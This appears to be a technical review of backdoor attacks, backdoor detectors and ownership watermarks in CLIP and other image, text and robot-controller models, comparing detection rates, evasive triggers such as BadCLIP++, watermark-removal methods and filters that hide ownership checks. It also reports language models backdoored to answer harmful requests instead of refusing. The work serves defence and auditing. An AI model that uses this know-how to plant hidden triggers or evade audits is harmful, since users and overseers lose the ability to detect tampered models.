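Even a false-alarm rate of 0.28% produces many false alarms in a collection this large. If 230 of 2.3 million pictures had triggers, the filter would catch about 218 of them but also flag about 6,400 clean ones, so only one in 30 flagged pictures would have a trigger. That is accurate enough for deleting pictures but not for accusing whoever uploaded them. Deletion also has little effect on accuracy, since removing a tenth of the data changed accuracy on ImageNet by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points.

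The filter is weaker when the image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). When set to catch 95% of the patches, DAO also flags 30% of clean pictures, and the plain distance flags 6%. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the remaining data. The scan takes 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, but training the first model takes about 100 GPU hours.

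If 5% of the data have a trigger, a batch contains about 100 triggered pictures, so a triggered picture could easily have 16 triggered neighbours. The plain distance still separated triggered from clean pictures perfectly, so isolation from clean pictures can't fully explain these results. Triggered pictures also seem to lie further from one another than clean pictures do from their neighbours. At 10%, DAO's AUROC fell to 0.65, but using 256 neighbours instead of 16 brought it back to nearly 1.

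Huang and colleagues tested poisoned pretraining data but did not test trigger-aware prompts. In Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP, the provider tunes the prompt, so the customer never receives the triggered training images and cannot filter them out.

The filter would probably miss them anyway, because BadCLIP's trigger moves the image features only slightly. In the earlier example of 512 independent features, each shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the typical distance to a clean picture grows only from $\sqrt{2\times512}=32.0$ to $\sqrt{2\times512+512\times0.2^2}\approx32.3$, which is well within the normal variation between pictures. It would be better to look for isolated pictures in the outputs of BadCLIP's small prompt network, because the trigger moves those outputs much further.

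### A birthday cake in public data

Huang and colleagues also ran the filter on CC3M without adding any triggers and looked through the highest-scoring pictures. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Such useless pairs help explain why removing 10% of the data does so little harm.

Huang and colleagues also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These make up about 0.03% of the collection, three times the share that was enough for the patch attack. They then used a version of *Neural Cleanse* to search for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with this caption. The resulting patterns worked on 92.4% of ImageNet pictures in their own model and on 98.9% in a public OpenCLIP model trained on the related collection CC12M. They conclude that the cake is an unintentional backdoor.

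The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. The cake search started from a picture of a birthday cake, while the comparison searches, which targeted "great white shark", started from random values and produced patterns that worked on only 45% and 13% of pictures. A cake pasted over a photograph could match a cake caption in any good model, so starting a shark search from a picture of a shark would be a fairer comparison. If the cake is a real backdoor, a public model can have a trained-in trigger that nobody planted, and finding one wouldn't prove that an attacker or owner put it there.

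### Accurate and random descriptions

The operator of a running service may have neither the training data nor the weights, so *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses only the features that the model returns for pictures and texts. GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions of each class, mentioning, for example, a goldfish's colour and fins. It also writes an unrelated sentence, which the method appends to the usual "a photo of a goldfish".

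A clean picture usually matches the accurate descriptions much better than the ones with a random sentence. A triggered picture responds less to this change, presumably because the trigger has replaced much of the information about its content. With $s_j$ as the averaged features of the accurate descriptions for class $j$ and $r_j$ as those of the description with the random sentence, the score is

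$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\cos(f(x),s_j)-\cos(f(x),r_j)\Big].$$

The detector flags pictures with a low score. Because the score is a sum over all classes, computing it doesn't require knowing the correct class or the attacker's target.

If all features have length one, the detector's formula simplifies to $f(x)\cdot w$, where $w=\sum_j(s_j-r_j)$ is the same for every picture. The detector therefore measures how far the image features point in one fixed direction. This makes it fast enough to check 50,000 pictures in about three minutes, while TeCo, a method that distorts each picture in many ways, needed over ten hours. However, an attacker could try to train a trigger that moves the features towards the target without moving them along $w$. Niu and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

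On ImageNet, with four ordinary attacks and three target classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.930 to 0.993. The random sentences have to be short. With Blended as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.64 when the maximum sentence length rose from 10 words to 30.

Niu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but they suggest setting the threshold at the lowest score among some clean pictures. With 1,000 such pictures, about one in 1,000 new clean pictures would fall below the threshold. But the detector might then miss most triggered pictures. Its AUROC averaged 0.964 for one of the target classes. If the scores of clean and triggered pictures had normal distributions with the same spread, it would catch only about 29% of the triggered ones. Accepting 5% false alarms would raise this to 82%, but a busy service could hardly reject one clean picture in 20.

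Niu and colleagues also tested BDetCLIP and three older detectors on trigger-aware prompts. They adapted BDetCLIP by combining the prompt's learned context with the random text, and it reached an AUROC of 0.977 on Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP. Triggered images can therefore be recognised even when the trigger also changes the text features. However, the test covered only one dataset (Caltech101) and one target class, and the adapted version needs access to the learned prompt.

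Comparing texts may not be necessary. STRIP, an older method that doesn't use descriptions, did slightly better at 0.987. It blends each picture with others and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. BadCLIP's trigger probably survives the blending because it was trained to work on almost any picture.

### Painting over suspicious regions

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, try to remove the trigger and classify the rest of the picture. Their method, CLIPGuard, works in four stages:

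1. It divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the image features move.
2. In the cells with the largest effect, a segmentation model outlines separate regions.
3. It fills in each region $s$ to match its surroundings, which gives a new picture $\hat x_s$, and calculates a score for the region.
4. It keeps the repairs for regions with high scores and classifies the resulting picture.

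The score adds the movement of the image features to the average loss of similarity with the $k$ best-matching descriptions $t$:

$$\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\rVert_2+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t}\Big[\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f(\hat x_s),g(t))\Big].$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two parts. If CLIP classifies an image as a banana only because of a small sticker, removing the sticker changes both parts a lot.

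The table shows averages in per cent. The ordinary attacks include patches, blended patterns and printed objects. The newer attacks include misleading words written in the picture, which work without a backdoor.

| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ordinary attacks | 98.41 | 3.22 | 90.04 | 83.95 |
| STL-10, newer attacks | 96.64 | 3.49 | 88.87 | 83.40 |
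| ImageNet subset, ordinary attacks | 98.07 | 4.18 | 58.26 | 54.69 |
| ImageNet subset, newer attacks | 97.42 | 3.15 | 58.06 | 55.01 |

The 58% accuracy on the ImageNet subset is surprisingly low. CLIP models reach roughly that on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while this subset has only ten, chosen to be easy to tell apart. The paper doesn't explain the result.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give no false-alarm rate either, but the loss of clean accuracy sets a lower limit on it. CLIPGuard can change a picture's classification only by altering the picture. Accuracy on clean STL-10 pictures fell by 6.1 percentage points in the first row, so CLIPGuard must have altered at least 6.1% of them. The true share is probably higher, because many needless repairs would leave the classification unchanged.

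False alarms are hard to avoid with this score. In a clean picture of a dog, removing the dog also moves the features a lot and lowers the similarity to "a photo of a dog". Only the thresholds separate a trigger from the main object, and one has to be set for each dataset. An operator would need some clean pictures to set it, although the method is supposed to work without any.

With an 8-by-8 grid, the defence took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet subset. These times may be acceptable for a security check but would be slow for a search engine.

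The tests didn't include trigger-aware prompts. CLIPGuard seems poorly suited to BadCLIP's trigger, because faint noise over the whole picture has no suspicious region, and covering one of 64 cells leaves about 98% of the noise in place. But CLIPGuard cut the success rate of Blended, which also covers the whole picture, to about 6%. It's hard to see how repairing a few regions could do this, so CLIPGuard should be tested directly on BadCLIP. A local patch such as TrAP's should be easier for it to handle.

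### Triggers designed to avoid detection

All the figures for ordinary attacks come from triggers not designed to evade these detectors. Huang and colleagues did test one attacker who penalised high outlier scores during training, and detection improved slightly. An attacker who only poisons data can't change the training, but she can choose the trigger and captions more carefully.

In Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, which has no trigger-aware prompt, the attacker optimises a small patch so that triggered pictures have image features similar to the target class's and match its descriptions. BDetCLIP's AUROC on this dual-embedding attack was only 0.694, compared with 0.794 for STRIP. After the model was trained further with CleanCLIP, a repair method, BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909, even though the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. CLIPGuard did much better in its own tests, reducing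 the attack's success rate from over 98% to between 2% and 3.4%, perhaps because the patch is confined to one place.

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the successor, uses a pattern like a QR code at a random position. It adds a phrase about the target to the original caption instead of replacing it, because a caption that doesn't fit the picture can give the attack away. The attacker picks pictures that are already close to the target and optimises the pattern so that triggered pictures lie near real pictures of the target. With 1,500 poisoned pairs out of 500,000, the attack succeeded on 99.99% of ImageNet pictures.

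Liang and colleagues tested three data filters. One, VDC, uses a multimodal language model to check whether an image matches its caption. Another, PSBD, measures how much a prediction changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The table shows the percentage of triggered samples caught, followed where available by the percentage of clean samples flagged.

| Attack | DAO | VDC | PSBD |
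|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets' patch | 78.3 | 89.2 / 28.9 | 94.2 / 49.9 |
| Blended | 94.3 | 87.5 / 22.7 | 91.4 / 49.9 |
| Dual-embedding attack | 72.8 | 64.4 / 22.9 | 92.8 / 50.2 |
| BadCLIP++ | 68.4 | 58.2 / 29.4 | 0.3 / 50.4 |

Catching 68% of the 1,500 pairs isn't enough, because the rest would still make up about 0.1% of the data, ten times the share that Huang and colleagues needed for their patch attack.

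The DAO results are hard to compare with the original ones because Liang and colleagues used 64 neighbours instead of 16, scored pictures from a validation set and gave no figures for false alarms. Their filter missed even the simple patch 22% of the time, so it seems weaker than Huang and colleagues' version. Repeating the test with the original settings would show how much of the drop is due to the attack.

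The PSBD scores carry a strong signal, but in the opposite direction from the one the filter assumes. The filter flags half of the clean pictures and almost none of the triggered ones. Reversing the rule would catch 99.7% of the triggered pictures but also flag about half of the clean ones. A defender doesn't know in advance which way to apply the rule, but could look for samples with unusual scores in either direction.

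The detectors tested on images in use, including BDetCLIP, also did little better than guessing against BadCLIP++. Their curves of detections against false alarms lie close to the diagonal. CLIPGuard wasn't tested, but it would be an interesting candidate because the 16-by-16-pixel pattern is small enough to fit into one of CLIPGuard's grid cells.

If detection fails, a customer can try to repair the model. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) adds learned vectors to the later layers of the image encoder. Training pushes the features away from their original values while keeping the classification correct, so the model should retain only what it needs for the task. The method used 16 labelled pictures per class and trained only 0.27% of the parameters. It reduced the dual-embedding attack's success rate on ImageNet from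 99.83% to 2.76%, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 89.70%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 61%, but on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult pictures, it fell from 31% to 17%. The six attacks in the main experiments didn't include trigger-aware prompts.

An attack that survives filtering and repair can also serve as a durable ownership trigger. Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++ as a watermark for an embedding service, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1 in 10,000. With triggers in 0.3% of the training data, the detection rate was 98.5% before repair with CleanCLIP and 97.1% after.

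## Do backdoor detectors find ownership triggers?

Backdoor detectors find some ownership triggers, depending mostly on the type of trigger. A patch that makes a model assign every picture to one class works the same way whether an owner or an attacker planted it, so a detector that finds an attacker's patch will also find an owner's. Detectors often miss triggers that use unrelated pictures or noise, or that stay inactive until needed. Most of the direct tests date from 2019 to 2023 and cover small image classifiers. Newer ones cover image encoders, image generators and models that write text. We have not yet found a test of a CLIP watermark against a current backdoor detector.

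### Early tests on image classifiers

Fu and Li (2023), in *OVLA*, ran *Neural Cleanse* on classifiers with no watermark, with an ordinary backdoor watermark, and with their own watermark. *Neural Cleanse* looks for an unusually small patch that makes a classifier assign every picture to one class. The deviation in the table compares the size of the recovered patch with the median, and is negative if the patch is smaller.

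| Dataset | Measure | No watermark | Ordinary watermark | OVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Patch size | 77.7 | 2.2 | 47.6 |
| | Deviation | 0.03 | −3.44 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch size | 71.8 | 7.5 | 31.9 |
| | Deviation | 1.92 | −1.36 | 0.19 |

Their version of the test flags a model if the deviation is below −1 and the patch works on more than 90% of pictures. The ordinary watermark met both conditions on both datasets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. If the deviation has the same scale as the original *Neural Cleanse* score, that method's threshold of 2 would have missed the CIFAR-10 watermark.

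OVLA avoids detection by keeping the trigger inactive. The owner chooses a secret change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$ and trains the classifier $f$ so that, for a triggered picture $x'$,

$$f(x';\theta)=\text{correct label},\qquad f(x';\theta+\delta)=\text{planted label}.$$

*Neural Cleanse* searches the model with weights $\theta$, where the trigger has no effect. After the owner added $\delta$ to the weights, the model gave the planted label to at least 99.9% of triggered pictures. But the owner needs the suspect model's weights to add $\delta$, so she can't use this ownership check against a paid service. An attacker could hide a backdoor in the same way, but would have to change the weights while the model is in use, which Fu and Li consider unlikely in most settings.

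In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) used a small pattern with pixel values far outside the normal range. *Neural Cleanse* didn't find it, which they attribute to its assumption that a trigger is a small change to the picture. They then extended its search to extreme values and tested 60 watermarked and 60 clean models from six tasks. The extended version flagged 11 of the clean models and 6 of the watermarked ones, and it named the wrong target class in all six. ABS, a detector that stimulates individual neurons and checks for abnormal outputs, found nothing in ten watermarked CIFAR-10 models.

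Chance could easily explain the difference between 6 and 11, so the extended detector couldn't tell the two groups apart. But the detector's limitations may explain this as much as the watermark does. Even with the original search, clean traffic-sign classifiers had an average score of 2.1, above the threshold for an alarm. The comparison also included no models with an ordinary backdoor, so it couldn't show whether the detector could find anything in these networks.

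Another drawback of extreme pixel values is that ordinary image files can't store them, so an owner couldn't send the trigger to a service that accepts only such files.

### Why unrelated pictures are hard to find

*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) compared three types of trigger: text printed on a picture, a fixed noise pattern, and pictures unrelated to the classifier's task. *Neural Cleanse* recovered the text triggers about as well as it recovers ordinary backdoors. With noise and unrelated pictures, the recovered patterns didn't clearly show which class had the watermark.

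The difference arises because trigger inversion favours small patches that move any picture into the target class. Printed text works on any picture and covers only a few pixels, so the search finds a small patch for the target class. Noise also works on any picture, but it covers the whole picture, so the search does not favour it. An unrelated picture used as a trigger may have no effect on other pictures. If the owner trains a classifier to label a handwritten "1" as an airplane, the search would probably have to cover most of a picture of a dog with the digit to get the same label, and a patch that large could change a clean model's label too.

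The abstract images of Adi and colleagues are harder still, because no single pattern or target class connects them.

Owners can also choose a response that the search doesn't cover. *Neural Cleanse* missed the watermark in *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023), which presents a method for tracing leaks in federated learning. The paper suggests this happened because *Neural Cleanse* searches only the classifier's ordinary classes, and the watermark's labels lie outside them.

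However, a thief doesn't have to detect a watermark to remove it. Aiken and colleagues assume that every stolen model has one. They recover candidate patterns, reset the neurons that respond much more strongly to these patterns than to ordinary pictures, and retrain the model briefly. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The column for unmarked models gives the highest rate at which an unmarked model produced the planted answers by chance during training.

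| Trigger | Success before | Success after | Unmarked model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | 1.4 | 5 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Noise | 100 | 0.5 | 4 | 89.0 | 84.1 |
| Unrelated pictures, one class | 99.9 | 16 | 52 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
| Abstract images, added after training | 100 | 7 | 12 | 91.6 | 88.3 |
| Abstract images, trained in from the start | 100 | 7 | 12 | 91.9 | 84.7 |

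In every row, the remaining success rate is too low to prove ownership. The thief needed 0.6% of the original amount of training data for the first three triggers and 10.8% for the abstract images. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7 points, which a thief with little data of her own might well accept. The 52% in the third row should also concern owners, because the unrelated pictures were handwritten digits and even an unmarked classifier sometimes labeled half of them as airplanes.

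### Traces in the weights

A detector can identify a watermarked model without recovering its trigger. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise watermarked models from their first-layer weights and their average internal activity on ordinary pictures. For text triggers, the network trained on 294 models and classified another 33 without a mistake. For noise triggers, which are hard to recover by trigger inversion, 113 models were enough for perfect results.

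The test was easy because all the models classified handwritten digits and the researchers had trained them themselves. The watermark pictures also made up about 10% of the training data, a large share that probably left a strong trace. Even a perfect result on 33 models is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. More importantly, Shafieinejad and colleagues report no test of whether the network could learn from one type of trigger and recognise another. An auditor would need it to do this, because they can't expect to know an owner's method in advance.

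### Triggers that fade and return

An audit's result can also depend on when it takes place. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, tested five watermarking methods on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of network. All five lost trigger accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned the models on new pictures, and none was consistently better than the others.

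They then trained the weakened models on the original training data, without any triggers. This sometimes restored the watermark completely. They suggest that moderate fine-tuning leaves the weights near their old position, so training on the original data can move them back. Recovery was clearest for unrelated pictures and weakest for printed text, where further training sometimes reduced trigger accuracy. Recovery was less reliable after fine-tuning with larger steps.

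A model could therefore pass an audit while its trigger is weak, then respond to the trigger again after more training. The study didn't run any detectors, so it's unknown how weak a trigger must be for them to miss it. An attacker's backdoor might return in the same way, which is worth testing before customers rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

Unrelated pictures are useful to owners because they are hard to find by trigger inversion and recover well. They also transfer better to copies trained on the model's answers. These copies gave the planted label to between 18% and 97% of unrelated pictures, but to less than 9% of pictures with printed text. In most cases, triggers lasted longer when they all had the same target class, but most trigger-inversion methods look for a shared target class.

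### Encoders and the missing test on CLIP

An image encoder returns features instead of classes, so detectors made for classifiers don't suit it well. *SSL-WM* (2022) presents a watermark for encoders trained without labels, and reports that *Neural Cleanse*, ABS and MNTD all failed to find it. MNTD, which uses a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models, detected none of the watermarked encoders. Part of the evidence that *Neural Cleanse* failed is that the patches it recovered didn't overlap with the real trigger. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a recovered patch can activate a backdoor from a completely different place, as it did in one of the original face recognisers.

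Four years later, *ArmSSL* tested the same watermark with DECREE, a trigger-inversion method designed for encoders. DECREE needs no list of classes because it searches for a patch that makes the features of different pictures alike. It flags the encoder if the patch covers less than 10% of the picture. In tests on 64 clean and 64 watermarked encoders for each watermarking method, DECREE detected SSL-WM and another watermark, SSLGuard, with 99% accuracy and flagged about 3% of clean encoders. A more suitable detector therefore easily found a watermark that three others had missed, so a mark that current detectors miss may not stay hidden.

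These encoders process only images. For CLIP, the nearest evidence comes from attacks. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* uses everyday objects such as a clock or a cushion as triggers, so detectors have no fixed patch to recover. Of ten CLIP models backdoored this way, DECREE detected none and another detector, SSL-Cleanse, detected one. Few owners would want such a trigger, because a customer's ordinary picture of a clock could activate it.

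More encouragingly for auditors, CLIP-Inspector detected BadCLIP's trigger-aware backdoor in nine of ten prompt-tuned models. The *SWAP* study used the same attack as an ownership trigger. CLIP-Inspector should find the trigger about as often in an owner's prompt, because the weights contain no record of why someone added it.

The other prompt watermarks would probably be harder to find. CLIP-Inspector searches only the classes on the auditor's list. If that list omits BWAP's made-up class "Target", the search may miss the watermark for the same reason that *Neural Cleanse* missed the one with labels outside the ordinary classes. SWAP's own watermark is the order of four extra classes, so it has no trigger for trigger inversion to recover.

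These predictions would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could tune 100 prompts with each of the three watermarks and 300 clean ones, spread over varied tasks, and run CLIP-Inspector on all 600 without telling the people judging the results which are which. They would run the BWAP prompts twice, once with "Target" on the list and once without. If the detector found 90 of 100 prompts with a given watermark, the true detection rate would probably lie between 82% and 95%. The 300 clean prompts would give a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate than the ten in the original test. Each scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour, so the experiment would take at most about 700 GPU hours.

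The same prompts could be used to test Shafieinejad and colleagues' approach. Soft prompts are small, so training a classifier on several hundred of them takes little compute. The test should mainly check whether a classifier trained on BadCLIP and BWAP prompts also recognises SWAP prompts. Watermarks inside the CLIP encoders would need a separate experiment with DECREE or SEER, and preparing enough encoders would take far more compute.

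### Catching the owner's questions

A thief who runs a stolen model can watch for ownership checks instead of inspecting the weights. Watching also threatens found triggers, which an inspection would miss. Zhao and colleagues built such a filter, the Semantic Divergence Attack, to test fingerprints for models that answer questions about pictures. It compares each question and answer with what an independent reference model would predict. If either is too unusual, the filter gives the customer the reference model's answer instead, which removes the evidence of ownership.

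For questions, the filter uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text of $T$ tokens is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $w_t$ given the preceding tokens. A perplexity of 76 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 76 equally likely tokens. The last two columns show the watermark success rate, in per cent, with the filter in place.

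| Type of query | Average perplexity | Range | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 76 | 10–805 | – | – |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 2,467 | 1,390–7,196 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prefixes (Proflingo) | 1,261 | 1,028–1,611 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger images (PLA) | 47 | 28–74 | 7 | 11 |
| Trigger images (SIF) | 45 | 31–54 | 86 | 85 |

Instructional fingerprints and adversarial prefixes contain text so unusual that their perplexities don't overlap with those of ordinary questions. PLA's questions look normal because the trigger is in the picture, but its answers are detectable because a reply such as "CVPR Conference" has almost nothing in common with what another model would write about a photograph. SIF evades detection because its answers describe the picture and carry the ownership evidence in their choice of words.

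Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to judge whether an exchange looked like an ownership check. It flagged 86% of PLA's exchanges and 4% of SIF's. They don't report how many ordinary exchanges it flagged, so the 4% may be no higher than its false alarm rate.

Despite these results, a thief can still weaken SIF. Recompressing incoming pictures damages it far more than the filter does and requires no detection. Rewording the model's answers was less effective and left a success rate of 78% on LLaVA-1.5.

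*Cert-LAS* (2026) reports a similar weakness in text-to-image models. A check for words that don't fit their context exposed the triggers of the SleeperMark watermark more than 95% of the time, while a check of the generated pictures caught only 2.45%. *Cert-LAS* calls this an inherent limitation of backdoor watermarks. That seems too strong, since an owner could try to find trigger phrases that read naturally. However, customers would be more likely to use such phrases by accident.

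### Secrecy against auditability

Auditors want to be able to find every trigger in a model, including those that owners want to hide from thieves. If an ownership trigger works in the same way as a backdoor, a better detector helps customers get a safe model, but it also helps thieves get an unmarked one. Aiken and colleagues draw the same conclusion about defences in general, expecting better protection against backdoors to make watermarks less effective.

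The conflict is especially clear in federated learning. In *FedTracker*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) list backdoor removal among the threats to a jointly trained model's watermark, but they also warn against letting every participant embed a private mark. The others can hardly check what such a mark contains, so a malicious participant could embed a backdoor instead. They therefore have a trusted server embed the marks.

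Hiding a trigger may hinder auditors more than thieves. A thief can act on a vague suspicion, because trying to remove a watermark that isn't there only makes the model somewhat less accurate, and replacing a few harmless answers does even less damage. The Semantic Divergence filter wrongly flagged just under 5% of ordinary queries, which a thief could tolerate. An auditor needs much stronger evidence before rejecting a model or accusing its provider.

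Keeping the trigger secret may matter more for CLIP prompts than for small classifiers. In the repair experiments with CLIP-Inspector, further tuning was far less effective without the recovered trigger. A thief who can't find the trigger would therefore have more trouble removing the backdoor.

An owner could reduce the conflict by telling licensed customers that the model contains an ownership trigger and naming its target class, while keeping the trigger itself secret. If an audit flagged a different class, the customer would know that the declared trigger didn't explain the alarm. If it flagged the declared class, the customer still couldn't rule out an attacker who had chosen the same target. Naming the class would also help any thief who heard about it, because the thief would need to search only that class.

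Even this depends on the provider knowing about the trigger. Dai and colleagues point out that developers who train on a watermarked dataset typically don't know about the mark, which their models inherit. If an auditor found a working trigger in such a model and asked the developer to explain it, she could honestly say she didn't know about it.

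## Can an ownership check reveal someone else's backdoor?

An ownership check is unlikely to reveal someone else's backdoor, because it tests for a single trigger that the owner already knows, while an attacker's backdoor has a different trigger and usually a different response. Some of the owner's methods are still useful to a backdoor auditor, and several recent defences involve planting a backdoor to suppress or expose a malicious one.

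### One known key or any possible trigger

Let $x\oplus\tau$ be picture $x$ with trigger $\tau$ added. An owner who planted trigger $\tau_k$ with response $r_k$ checks whether the suspect model $S$ satisfies

$$\Pr_x\big[S(x\oplus\tau_k)=r_k\big]\ge\theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. An auditor has no key, so she has to find out whether any trigger works:

$$\exists\,(\tau,r):\quad \Pr_x\big[S(x\oplus\tau)=r\big]\ge\theta .$$

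The owner's check tests only for a trigger she already knows about. Whether the model passes or fails, it could still respond to other triggers.

Searching also raises the risk of false alarms, because the auditor tests every possible target class while the owner tests one trigger. For each class, the auditor picks the most effective pattern she can find, so even a clean model looks somewhat suspicious.

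*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from models that write text. The researchers gave nine models backdoors that made them answer harmful requests instead of refusing. The attacker's triggers worked on 55% to 93% of requests. The researchers' own trigger, the word "BadMagic", worked on only 5% to 34% before they trained it into the models, and in several models it worked little or no better than using no trigger.

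The clearest exception was a Llama model whose real trigger was a meaningless string of letters. The unrelated key "BadMagic" worked on 33% of requests to that model, compared with 5% without a trigger, so an unrelated key can weakly activate a similar backdoor. But an owner would probably miss this because she checks for her own response. If she expects "ICLR Conference." and the model gives a harmful answer, she counts that as a failed match.

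In another test, the attacker's backdoor made the model respond with a fixed insult, which is closer to the way many ownership triggers work. Before the researchers planted their own trigger, it produced that insult at most 5% of the time.

### How GuardVLA treats other hidden messages

GuardVLA, the robot-controller watermark by Sun and colleagues, goes further by training its detector to reject other people's marks. The detector looks for the trace of one message hidden in the training pictures and learns to give a low score to a "noise" model, whose training pictures carried other messages. In the main results, the detection confidence for noise models never exceeded 0.42%.

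A controller with a foreign trigger should therefore get the verdict "unwatermarked". The protocol's only other verdicts are "watermarked" and "crashed", and "crashed" means the controller fails its ordinary tasks. An attacker's backdoor wouldn't cause a crash verdict, because the test doesn't include the attacker's trigger. "Unwatermarked" would be correct about ownership, but a customer could easily misread it as evidence that the controller has no backdoor.

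The noise models are only a rough stand-in for someone else's backdoor. Every picture got a new random message, so these models were never exposed to one consistent foreign mark, and none of the messages was linked to a wrong movement. Sun and colleagues cite BadVLA, an attack that makes controllers produce wrong movements. Running the existing detector on a BadVLA controller would be a more direct test and wouldn't require training a new detector. I expect the score would be close to zero.

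Whether GuardVLA rejects other messages also depends on the weight given to the classification loss. For VLA-Adapter, one of the three controllers, Sun and colleagues set it to 8. Above 9, confidence rose substantially for noise models, and below 7, it rose for clean models. They warn that a poor choice could cause false positives on models with different secrets. Such an error wouldn't make GuardVLA a backdoor detector, because it would label the model a stolen copy.

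An owner can't turn GuardVLA into a general scanner by trying every message either. Six bits allow only 64 messages, but each detector needs its own watermarked model, which takes about 227 GPU hours to train. Training all 64 models would take more than 14,000 GPU hours, and the owner could then recognise only copies of those models.

### The clean controller that scored 98%

Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler detector with a classifier head but no trigger projector. It gave 99.90% confidence for the watermarked controller and 0.02% for the noise model, but it also gave 98.01% for an official clean controller that it hadn't seen in training. With the projector added, the confidence for a clean controller was 0.01%.

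They attribute the failure to overfitting, which is plausible. The head had 289 million parameters and only had to separate one model from two others. It could have relied on any accidental difference between them, and the official controller apparently shared whatever feature the head had learned.

More scores from the same model don't reveal this problem, so what matters is how many independent models the detector has cleared. If it would falsely flag a share $p$ of clean models, the chance that it clears $n$ of them in a row is

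$$(1-p)^n .$$

Clearing one clean model is compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 95%. Even pooling the nine clean results in the main tables, across different controllers and detectors, only lowers that limit to about 28%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 clean models with no false alarms.

Classifiers that learn to recognise backdoored models from examples have the same weakness. An auditor who trains one on a few clean and backdoored models may end up with a detector that works only on models from those training runs.

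### Planted triggers as a test for detectors

Ownership triggers are useful for measuring how often a backdoor detector misses a backdoor. Whoever plants a trigger knows its pattern, target class and expected response, so they can check the detector's output against them. Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector this way, using planted attack backdoors, and an auditor could do the same with ownership triggers before examining a customer's model.

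She has to plant several kinds, because the results vary greatly between them:

| Planted trigger | Targets found by CLIP-Inspector, out of 10 | By Pixel Backdoor, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended (visible pattern) | 10 | 10 |
| SIBA (few changed pixels) | 10 | 6 |
| BadCLIP (faint noise) | 9 | 6 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 8 | 2 |

Pixel Backdoor missed eight of ten WaNet backdoors but none of the Blended ones, so an auditor who calibrated it only with Blended triggers would wrongly conclude that it misses nothing. Watermarks that use unrelated pictures would need their own test, because a method that detects patches well may not detect them.

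Known triggers can also help to set the alarm threshold. Jindal and colleagues recommend choosing it on a small set of clean and backdoored models by maximising Youden's $J$,

$$J=\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate},$$

and then leaving it fixed for audits with the same number of classes and search pictures. $J$ gives both rates equal weight, which suits a test set better than real deliveries, where most models are clean. An auditor who expects few backdoors should choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

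An auditor can also use reference models by trying a recovered pattern on clean prompts she tuned herself, just as an owner tries her trigger on independently developed models. The auditor can then compare the success rates with the same statistical tests, provided she corrects for the number of classes searched.

### Trapdoors and defensive stamps

A defender can also plant a trigger as a trap. This trigger, called a trapdoor, offers an attacker's search for adversarial images an easy route to a wrong answer. The resulting images then tend to affect the model in the same way as the trapdoor, so the defender, who knows that effect, can recognise them. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, mention this honeypot method, by Shan, among earlier benign uses of backdoors.

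A trapdoor wouldn't catch somebody who already has a working backdoor, because they don't need to search. But it could mislead an auditor who uses trigger inversion. That method also searches for an easy way to make the model predict a particular class, so it might lead the auditor to the ownership trigger and away from a second backdoor.

Liu and colleagues plant a backdoor that reacts to the attacker's trigger. Their defender trains an image classifier on data that may contain triggered pictures. The defender uses an existing detection method to select the most suspicious 5%, puts a black stamp of 2 by 2 pixels in the corner of these pictures, and replaces suspicious labels with estimates of the correct ones. In the trained model, the stamp cancels the attacker's trigger, so the operator stamps every incoming picture.

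On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 99.45% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.4%. The model classified only 73% of triggered pictures correctly, because many of the estimated labels were wrong.

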